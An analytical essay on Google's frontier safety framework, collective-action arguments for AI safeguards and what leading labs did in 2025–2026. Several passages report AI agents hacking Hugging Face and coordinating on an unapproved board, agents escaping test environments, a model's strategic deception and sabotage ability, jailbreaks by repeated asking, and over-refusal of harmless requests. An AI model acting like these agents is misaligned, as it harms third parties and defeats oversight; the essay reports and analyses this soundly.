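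The main objection is that every competitor can make the same argument. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, told Mounk in an interview that two of the company's founders met at a safety lecture, and that when Elon Musk and Sam Altman discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, they wanted it to be safer than DeepMind. Each company can sincerely believe that the world is better off with a careful developer like itself in front, and together they produce the race they all fear. In the model, a third team raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67% if it behaves like the others. A newcomer reduces the danger only if it is careful enough to make up for the extra competition.

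The argument can justify dropping a safeguard that would seriously slow a developer down, but not one that would barely slow it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. A company's lead makes the world safer only if the company uses it to take more care. Anthropic has promised that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Google's framework contains no such promise.

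### What a conditional promise needs

A conditional promise can encourage cooperation only if it has a clear trigger, so that other companies know what they have to do. Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so nobody knows when to respond. Even Anthropic's early commitments to delay a model until its safeguards were ready were open to interpretation. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether such commitments had ever meant that a company would pause alone.

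The parties also need a way to verify that the condition is met. Askell and her colleagues compare two American attempts at industry self-regulation. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties.

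Finally, a company should state the minimum safeguards it will adopt whatever happens. This gets cooperation started when everyone else is waiting, and it leaves the public with some protection if the bargain fails.

#### The European Union's climate offer

In the Axios interview, Hassabis pointed to climate policy as a discouraging example of international cooperation. Climate policy also includes a clear example of a conditional promise. In 2007 the European Union committed to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did, and offered to make that 30% if others made similar efforts.

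The unconditional part worked well. The EU wrote the 20% target into law at the end of 2008, according to EUbusiness, before it knew what others would do. The European Commission (2009) could then tell other countries that the EU had already set an example. Outsiders could also follow the EU's progress through its published emissions inventories.

The trigger was much less clear. The Council of the EU said the EU would move to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and developing countries contributed "adequately". But comparable effort could mean equal costs, equal reductions from expected emissions or convergence towards equal emissions per person. CAN Europe (2009), a network of environmental groups, cited an analysis that averaged six such measures and arrived at a 35% cut for the EU. The network argued that most other developed countries had pledged more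 than the EU, even counting the EU's 30% offer. A government that wanted to stay at 20% could choose a different measure and conclude that the others had not done enough.

At a December 2009 summit, held during the Copenhagen climate conference, EU leaders kept the 20% target and left the 30% offer conditional. Friends of the Earth Europe complained that the EU would meet either target largely by offsetting, which means paying for cuts elsewhere. The EU formally repeated both pledges in January 2010, according to the European Commission's *European Union notifies EU emission reduction targets following Copenhagen Accord* (2010).

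The EU never adopted the 30% target for 2020, so the offer failed as a bargain. The 20% commitment survived because it was unconditional. The EU's emissions fell by about 30% anyway, partly because of the pandemic.

#### How version 2.0 compares

Google's adoption condition was weaker than the EU's offer in all three respects. The EU's trigger was open to dispute, but it concerned measurable quantities. "Similar protocols" has no agreed measure, and Google set no date by which others had to adopt them.

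Google also proposed no way to verify what others were doing. This would be hard for anyone. In July 2026, AI researchers wrote in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI. But a company that makes its safety measures depend on its rivals' conduct has some responsibility to explain how it will judge that conduct.

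Version 2.0 of the framework had no unconditional minimum either. The EU stated an emissions cut it would make in any case and offered a larger one if other countries acted too. Google attached its condition to all the protocols, including those that would burden it little, so none was certain to remain in place if cooperation failed.

A still more basic problem is that Google's framework contains no promise to act if others do. It says only that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on theirs, so rivals know that Google might hold back if they do. In an assurance game, a company deciding whether to pay for level 4 security needs to know that Google will join it if it goes ahead.

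In its current policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay its own development and deployment until it can, if a condition is met. It must have strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. This condition is hard to meet because one careless competitor is enough to break it, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is met. But a rival knows that its own safeguards could help to bind Anthropic, and Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do regardless of whether the condition is met.

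Google could have made a similar promise to test all its frontier models and maintain level 2 security whatever others did, and to adopt level 4 by a fixed date if named competitors agreed to do the same and let an outside auditor check. This would have protected Google from bearing the burden of level 4 alone, which is the legitimate concern behind the condition, and would have given its competitors a reason to agree.

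When Google deleted the adoption condition in version 3.0, it withdrew the warning but did not promise to raise its security if competitors raised theirs. If all its competitors moved to level 4 under the current rules, Google would lose one argument for staying lower, that its security matches theirs, but it would still not be committed to following them.

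## How much one company's safeguards achieve alone

Google's critics and defenders disagree mainly about the factual question of how much harm one careful developer's safeguards prevent by themselves. If they prevent a good deal, Google has little reason to wait for anyone else, but if they prevent nothing until every other developer has them too, adopting an expensive safeguard alone is a waste. The answer depends on how the efforts of several companies combine, and it differs from one kind of safeguard to another.

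### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one success is enough for the whole community.

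Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, every builder helps. If the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point, work anywhere else achieves nothing. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough. Varian notes that many real systems mix these cases.

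Google's effectiveness claim amounts to saying that some mitigations follow the weakest-link rule.

People contribute most willingly under the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in a public good is considerably milder under this rule than when contributions add up, and worse under the best-shot rule. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

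Varian also considered the case where one party acts first and the other can see what it did. Under the weakest-link rule, the second party matches the first, up to the level it would want for its own sake, so the first can safely choose that level. When contributions add up, the first party may do nothing and leave the work to the second. So if Google is right about the weakest link, it has more reason to go first, provided its rivals can see its safeguards and care enough about the danger to match them.

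That last condition might not hold. In Varian's model of a weakest-link system, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the level of protection. If costs vary between companies, each new company makes the system less reliable, because protection might cost it the most.

### Five developers and a thief

Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each company has a 20% chance per year of having its model's weights stolen, or 2% if it is well secured. These rates are invented, since Google's framework gives none. The benefit of securing one company depends on how thieves choose their targets and how much harm a second theft adds to the first.

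| Well-secured developers | Chance of harm if thefts are independent and the first does all the harm | Expected thefts per year if each adds equal harm | Chance of harm if one thief picks the weakest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 0.82 | 20% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 0.64 | 20% |
| 3 | 39.8% | 0.46 | 20% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 0.28 | 20% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.10 | 2% |

This case assumes that thefts are independent and that the first one causes all the harm, so the world avoids harm only if none of the five developers' weights are stolen. If no developer has good security, each has an 80% chance of avoiding theft. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, which leaves a 67.2% chance of harm. The first developer to adopt good security lowers the chance of harm by 7.4 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 16.6.

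The difference arises because good security lowers a company's own chance of theft by 18 percentage points, but this helps only in years when no other company loses its weights. With four poorly secured rivals, that happens in 41% of years, so the benefit is 41% of 18 points, or 7.4 points. With four well-secured rivals, it happens in 92% of years, so the benefit is 16.6 points.

Every developer that adopts good security prevents 0.18 thefts per year, whatever the others do. If each theft does equal harm, the first developer to adopt it prevents as much harm as the last.

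In this scenario, one thief makes one attempt a year, always against the least protected of five developers. If four of them spend heavily on security, the chance of harm stays at 20%, because the thief targets the fifth. It drops to 2% when the fifth also spends heavily.

Google's phrase "only if all" is literally true only if the thief knows which company is weakest, can attack any of them, and stops after one attempt. If he instead picks a target at random, each company that adopts good security lowers his chance of success by 3.6 points. If he tries all five in turn until he succeeds, his chance is the same as for independent thefts, and even one company adopting good security alone lowers it.

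Google's milder wording, that some mitigations lose much of their social value without broad adoption, is more accurate. If thefts are independent of one another, a company that adopts safeguards alone achieves less than half as much as the last company to adopt them.

By the same arithmetic, if four developers are well secured and Google isn't, the chance of harm is 26.2% instead of 9.6% when thefts are independent, and 20% instead of 2% when the thief picks the least secure developer. The lower figures assume all five are well secured. Going without a safeguard therefore adds more risk when more of the other companies have adopted it.

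### Protecting the weights

Real thieves differ in how freely they can choose their targets. A criminal gang that wants any capable hacking model can look for the easiest one to steal. A disgruntled employee can steal only from his own employer. A government's spies may want several companies' models, so they would still want Google's after stealing another company's.

The measures against insiders in Google's level 2+ therefore keep much of their value whatever rivals do. Google also points out that security protects against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. A Google model can only escape from Google, so weak security at other companies does not make this protection less useful.

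Strong security may also deter a thief entirely. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if defending costs less than attacking, relative to what each has at stake. Deterrence works less well with several developers, because a thief who gives up on Google may still find a rival worth robbing.

Google's claim is stronger for level 4 security on models that can automate AI research, since the first theft of such a model could do most of the harm. But when the first company builds such a model, thieves can't steal a comparable one elsewhere. Until a rival catches up, that company's security achieves the full 18-point reduction in the example, and it is the company that most needs to act before the others do.

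At the other extreme, a rival may publish the weights of an equally capable model. Google's protection against theft then does nothing to keep that capability from people who would misuse it. Researchers have measured how often this happens and how soon after a Google release.

### Misuse safeguards when a substitute exists

Refusals, monitoring and identity checks stop a would-be attacker only if he can't get the same help from another model. He can choose among models much more easily than a thief can choose among data centres, so misuse safeguards follow the weakest-link rule more closely than security against theft does. His obvious choice is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

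Government tests in 2026 found that some capable open-weight models had weak safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. These results understate how easily people can misuse the model, since anyone who runs it privately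 can remove its refusals.

Such substitutes are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

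But the substitutes are not as good as the best closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. CAISI tested how far several models could get in exploiting flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. An attacker who needs the stronger abilities of the best closed models still has to get past a leading company's safeguards.

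### How long the lead lasts

An ability that first appears in a closed model becomes available in downloadable, open-weight models after a lag. Safeguards on the leading models delay misuse of that ability by roughly the length of the lag. AISI calls this preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

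Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model and find the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. AISI and CAISI compare models on their own tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report results from a hacking-only version of Epoch's index in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

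| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, from January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
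| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best open-weight model, 177 for Amazon's |

The estimates differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that the difference could be chance.

Open models are probably further behind the frontier than the general estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests. It adds that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than published scores suggest.

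Hacking is one example of this lag. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alarmed governments with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match them. By October, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model available for download, scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

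Half a year isn't long for a hospital or a water company to repair its systems, but the delay starts again with each new closed model. As long as the leading companies guard their newest models, attackers who depend on open-weight ones stay months behind. Safeguards achieve much less on a model that open-weight rivals have already matched. Google's comparisons with rivals therefore make more sense for a model that has been out for a year than for a frontier model it is about to release.

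#### Whose safeguards buy the time

The lag between the leading closed models and open-weight models shows how much time all the leading closed developers gain together through their safeguards. Google alone gains only the time until someone else offers an equally capable model, open or closed, with weaker safeguards.

In October 2026, Google had no lead over its competitors. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's general index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169. If Anthropic or OpenAI had released one of these models without safeguards, Google's safeguards would have done little to keep similar abilities from attackers. These scores are good evidence for Google's claim that some of its protection depends on other companies.

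It is also a strong reason for Google to keep that protection. OpenAI and Anthropic put safeguards on their leading models. Without safeguards, Argon would probably have given attackers a better model than any they could download, and made the safeguards of Google's rivals largely pointless. Because the other frontier models are guarded, Google is like the last of the five developers, whose choice matters most.

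The leaders' own protections may also affect how long the lag is. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, a company that makes its model harder to extract capabilities from helps lengthen the lag. This too is partly a weakest-link problem, because a developer that wants to train on a leading model's answers can turn to whichever company guards them least.

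### Measuring what one release adds

To rely on marginal risk, a company has to measure it, and the result depends heavily on the baseline.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how a developer can compare its model either with the tools available at a fixed point in the past, such as 2023, or with whatever is available now. Suppose a novice could complete 10% of the steps of an attack with the tools of 2023, 50% with today's best open-weight model and 55% with a new closed model. The new model would add 45 percentage points compared with the 2023 tools, but only 5 compared with the open-weight model.

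The Forum sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline could hold a careful developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. A moving baseline lets small increases in risk add up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". In 2025 the Forum's members had not settled on one method. Anthropic, for example, used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess models before safeguards, while Microsoft compared its models with current tools, including open-weight models. Google uses a fixed baseline for its misuse thresholds and a moving one to judge its safeguards against misuse.

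A company also has to test the rival's model, and the choice of test can decide the answer. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | The three American models |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91% | 91% to 96% |
| Fixing real software problems (public) | 75% | 81% to 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 42% | 61% to 80% |

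GLM-5.2 nearly matches the American models on the science questions but is far behind them on the private programming test. The science results alone would suggest that releasing one of the American models adds almost no risk. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had created. A developer that relied on Z.ai's comparison would have overestimated GLM-5.2 as a substitute and so underestimated the risk of releasing its own model.

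CAISI's method is a useful template for such comparisons because it separates what a model can do from what the public can get it to do. Its staff tested the American models' capabilities without their outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, and turned those protections back on for the safeguard tests. Estimating marginal risk requires both results, because if Google's model is much more capable than the substitute, even a few failed refusals may add more harm than the substitute does with no refusals at all.

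Neither kind of test shows how attackers will behave. Suppose a new hacking model without safeguards would enable ten serious attacks a month that no open-weight model could. Safeguards would prevent up to 60 attacks if open-weight models catch up after six months, and up to 30 if they catch up after three. Defenders who use that time to repair their systems would prevent some later attacks as well. A comparison made on the day of release doesn't count these prevented attacks, because it covers only what is available that day.

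Open-weight models also help defenders, which makes their net effect harder to judge. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replied that attackers adapt much faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

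### When a company's own model does the harm

OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so the attack didn't begin with a criminal looking for the least protected model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirmed that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unapproved message board. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

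Better monitoring at OpenAI might have stopped the attack early, whatever precautions its rivals took.

The example of the five developers applies here too, if each has a 20% yearly chance that its agents cause a serious incident, or 2% with good safeguards. When the harm from separate incidents adds up, as it would for break-ins like this one, every company that improves its safeguards prevents the same amount of harm on average. If a single incident could be so catastrophic that a second hardly mattered, the first company to improve would cut the yearly chance of at least one incident by 7.4 percentage points, and the last would cut it by 16.6. The weakest-target case does not arise, because an agent that gets out of control at one company did not choose that company for its weak safeguards. Google's effectiveness claim is therefore weakest for these safeguards, which is consistent with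 its decision not to list rivals' models as a factor in judging them.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape from test environments, and reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't solve the problem.

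Google would still be exposed to the agents of a careless rival, as Hugging Face was to OpenAI's. It can reduce that danger by sharing what it learns. In its report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum lists shared information, early warning systems and tools for defenders among the protections a developer can provide. These come close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, because a company that finds a reliable way to catch misbehaving agents can publish it for the others to use. This is also the work companies are most likely to neglect, because each can hope another will do it.

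## What Google and its rivals have done in practice

Google's release decisions so far give little support to the fear that it would use other companies' carelessness as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards. In 2025, when Google could not tell whether a new model had reached its critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons, it added safeguards before releasing the model. In 2026, it kept its strongest model from the public for 13 days while it worked on protections against misuse. But these decisions were only a weak test of the language about other developers, because the precautions were a fairly small burden on Google and its closest rivals were taking similar ones.

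Google has also had little need to use its peer-comparison tests, which matter mainly once a model reaches a CCL. All three models in the table crossed an alert threshold, which is set slightly below a CCL, but Google concluded that none had reached the CCL.

| Model | Cyber uplift level 1 | CBRN uplift level 1 | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crossed the alert threshold, not the CCL | Did not cross the alert threshold | Added safeguards against hacking and tested more often |
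| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Crossed the alert threshold, not the CCL | Crossed the alert threshold; Google ruled out the CCL only after release | Added CBRN safeguards and made an internal safety case |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crossed the alert threshold, not the CCL | Did not cross the alert threshold, which Google had redefined | Kept safeguards in both areas |

Google reported the same cyber result for its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not reach the CCL, and Google kept its safeguards in place.

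### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model on 1 August 2025, when version 2.0 of the framework was in force. That version included the adoption condition, so it would have allowed Google to do less on the grounds that other developers lacked similar protocols.

In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company reported that the model knew enough about some CBRN scenarios to cross the alert threshold. It gave real help with some stages of an attack but left gaps in others. Google said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. It released the model without waiting for the answer, but with extra protection:

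- measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers
- monitoring for serious misuse
- limits or bans for abusive accounts
- attempts by testers to break these safeguards, including with jailbreaks

Google said that an internal safety case showed these measures addressed the risks it had found. It also said that turning a model's advice into a real weapon is hard because it requires restricted materials and specialised skills. Neither argument depends on what other companies do. The card's comparisons of Deep Think with OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 cover mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

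Version 2.0 of the framework only recommended RAND's security level 2 for a model at this CCL, but the card calls that level "required". This is some evidence that Google's staff treated the recommendation as a rule even though the adoption condition allowed them to depart from it.

It is weak evidence, though, because Google's security had already reached level 2, so the CBRN finding did not force the company to add protection. The safeguards against misuse were more of a burden, since they take staff time and can annoy customers. Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and it scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while staying safe. Google did not say how much of that came from the CBRN measures.

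Anthropic had also chosen the stricter protections under similar uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4, earlier in the same year as Deep Think. Google would therefore have made the same choice with Deep Think even if it had wanted only to match its most careful rival.

### Gemini 3 Pro

By the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, version 3.0 had replaced the adoption condition with the peer-comparison tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names no rival model when it explains why Google accepted the risk. The main reason was that the model had not reached any CCL, so the company did not need to justify its own safeguards by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere.

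The cyber result came closest to its CCL. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard challenges, each covering one difficult step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google then tested the model on 13 newer challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish, and it completed none. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL.

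#### A threshold that moved

The CBRN result is harder to interpret. Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro did better on a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology labs.

Google had changed the definition of the CCL in between. Under version 2.0, a model reached it if it could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. Under version 3.0, a model had to help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google said the new version was better calibrated to real-world harm.

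That may well be right. Experts whom Google asked to try to get dangerous help from the model found that it mostly saved time and rarely gave complete instructions. Outside testers similarly found that it offered minimal and sometimes negative value to people with less technical training. Google kept its CBRN safeguards even after deciding that the model no longer crossed the risk threshold.

Still, the episode shows that a company has easier ways to relax its obligations than citing a rival. It can redefine a threshold so that its model falls below it, and may then never have to address whether its safeguards match those of other companies. Critics who look only for clauses about competitors could miss such a change.

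#### Marginal risk measured against the web

Google used a kind of marginal reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro. Its experts asked how much the model helped beyond what a person could already find online, rather than beyond what other companies' AI offered. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which some novices could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. To measure manipulation, Google ran a study with 610 people that compared conversations with the model to flash cards presenting the same kinds of arguments.

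Google applies the same logic to its safeguards, which let the model answer a general question about hacking that names no target if the answer is easy to find online. Google considers an answer harmful if it gives concrete help with an attack, and harmless if it is abstract, generic or found in a textbook.

Google's test is stricter because its baseline is the web rather than other chatbots. Other chatbots can also save an attacker time, so a comparison with them would have made Gemini 3 Pro's contribution look smaller.

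#### Risks from the model itself

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. Google accepted this risk because the model was too weak to do severe damage. An earlier version, which Google considered similar enough to stand in for the final one, had solved only 3 of 11 challenges testing its awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 testing its stealth.

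Here too Google reasoned from its own model's abilities, as its framework would lead one to expect.

### The 13-day restriction on Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public "for now", as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). Outside Google, only members of its Fairwind Program, a scheme for vetted cybersecurity defenders, could use it. The programme had opened on 3 September with a smaller model and since signed up more than 650 organisations, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026).

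Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing capabilities like Argon's "requires a phased approach". Google gave two main reasons for this approach. It was still strengthening safeguards against the model's use for cyberattacks or weapons development, and it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access would widen to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan once the company was convinced the model was robust enough.

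None of these reasons involves weak safeguards at another company. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

#### What the restriction cost

Google had commercial reasons to hurry. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, noted that its previous flagship, Gemini 3, was almost a year old and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised a major release for June that never came. Argon also looked like a strong product. It scored 77.9% on a test of long software projects, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2%. According to a VentureBeat count cited by Riley, it led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts.

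But 13 days is a short delay for a model that was already months late, and Google could use the time to fix ordinary problems as well as dangerous ones. Mills cited a Bloomberg report that some employees had found Argon's performance lacking, which Google said was inaccurate. If the report was right, Google may have given up even less by waiting.

The restriction was also narrower than it sounds. Google gave Fairwind members and its internal teams a version of Argon without guardrails against hacking, because defenders need to find and exploit flaws to fix them. Google was therefore relying on its vetting of more than 650 organisations instead of on refusals. A criminal who gained access through one of those organisations would have had a more useful hacking tool than the public version.

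Thousands of Google employees were using the model before its general release. Argon agents were rewriting important software in a safer programming language, including the core of an operating system with more than 800,000 lines of code. Keeping a model from the public does not protect against it misbehaving in work like this. To guard against that, Google used separate monitors that follow the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended.

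#### The safety report

Google published its main safety documents after the first outsiders had access to Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa explained the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) on the day of the general release, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* is dated October.

The report is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has separate sections on the Fairwind Program, the monitoring of Google's agents, how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests, and how well they withstand jailbreaks. None of the headings on misuse or safeguards refers to other companies' models. This is only weak evidence that Google didn't compare its models with theirs, since a comparison could appear within any of those sections or in an internal safety case.

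Google found that Argon was not significantly accelerating AI research, so the model did not need security level 3 or 4. Google therefore seems not to have had to decide whether to pay for level 4 when its rivals will not, which is the decision critics worry about most.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models before Google did the same with Argon. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards in those two fields. Anthropic gives up some sales, or at least makes some customers wait, to keep the less guarded version from people it has not checked.

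On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own staff apply the thresholds, so the company could have argued for a lower rating and avoided its heaviest obligations.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Mills reports that OpenAI also said it was scrapping another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security issues. Abandoning a model can waste much of the money spent on it, so this may have been the most expensive step.

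OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop work without first getting its competitors to agree. It is weaker evidence of whether a company would keep expensive safeguards against misuse or theft after rivals dropped theirs, because OpenAI was responding to what its own model had done. Even a company that fully accepted marginal-risk reasoning would have had reason to stop in that situation.

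Mythos and Argon are closer to the cases that competitor clauses cover, because the danger was in what customers might do. But Google's peer-comparison tests would have been little help with Argon, because the closest rival models also had safeguards.

The restriction on Argon is only weak evidence that Google would keep its safeguards if rivals relaxed theirs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Google would keep them. A company that would do so might restrict a model like Argon 95% of the time. A company that would follow its rivals might restrict it 80% of the time, because those rivals were still being careful. On these invented figures, seeing the restriction raises the probability that Google would keep its safeguards from 50% to only 54%.

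A much better test would come if a rival released an equally capable model with poor safeguards and Google had to decide whether to keep its own. We could then expect Google to keep them if it is committed to them, and to weaken them if it only follows its rivals.

### Why the companies held back

The companies may have held back simply because they thought their models were dangerous. That most easily explains Google's caution over Deep Think, since the company added CBRN safeguards before it knew whether its own framework required them. But the companies would also have had other motives for holding back.

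Google may have been imitating its peers. It introduced its Fairwind Program after Anthropic began offering powerful hacking models to selected defenders, and it restricted Argon four weeks after OpenAI's Critical rating. Once two leading companies had treated such models as too risky for an ordinary launch, Google would have looked reckless releasing Argon to everyone at once.

If Google was mainly imitating other companies, its behaviour fits the adoption condition quite well, since they had acted first. That would support the argument from collective action, because it suggests that one company's precautions can encourage another's. But it would also suggest that Google might drop its precautions if the others stopped.

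Government pressure is another plausible motive. The American process for giving officials access to models before release is voluntary, but a developer that refused to take part would risk stricter rules. Officials might also have asked for more time to examine Argon, although Google did not give that reason for the delay in its announcement.

Fear of liability could have a similar effect. Once a company writes that its model is close to a dangerous threshold, a victim's lawyers can argue that it knew about the danger. ConductAtlas suggests that reporting a crossed alert threshold may also bring stricter duties under European law. Both risks give a company reason to keep its safeguards after publishing such a finding, whatever its rivals do.

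Safety can also help sell a model. Mills suggested that people might judge Google's long delay less harshly while OpenAI's agents were going rogue. A restricted launch also signals to customers that a model is unusually powerful, and it gives security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Fairwind members, an early reason to build on it.

The public record does not show which of these motives led companies to hold back. They did so when several of the motives favored restraint, so their restraint might not last if rivals became careless and governments and customers lost interest in safety.

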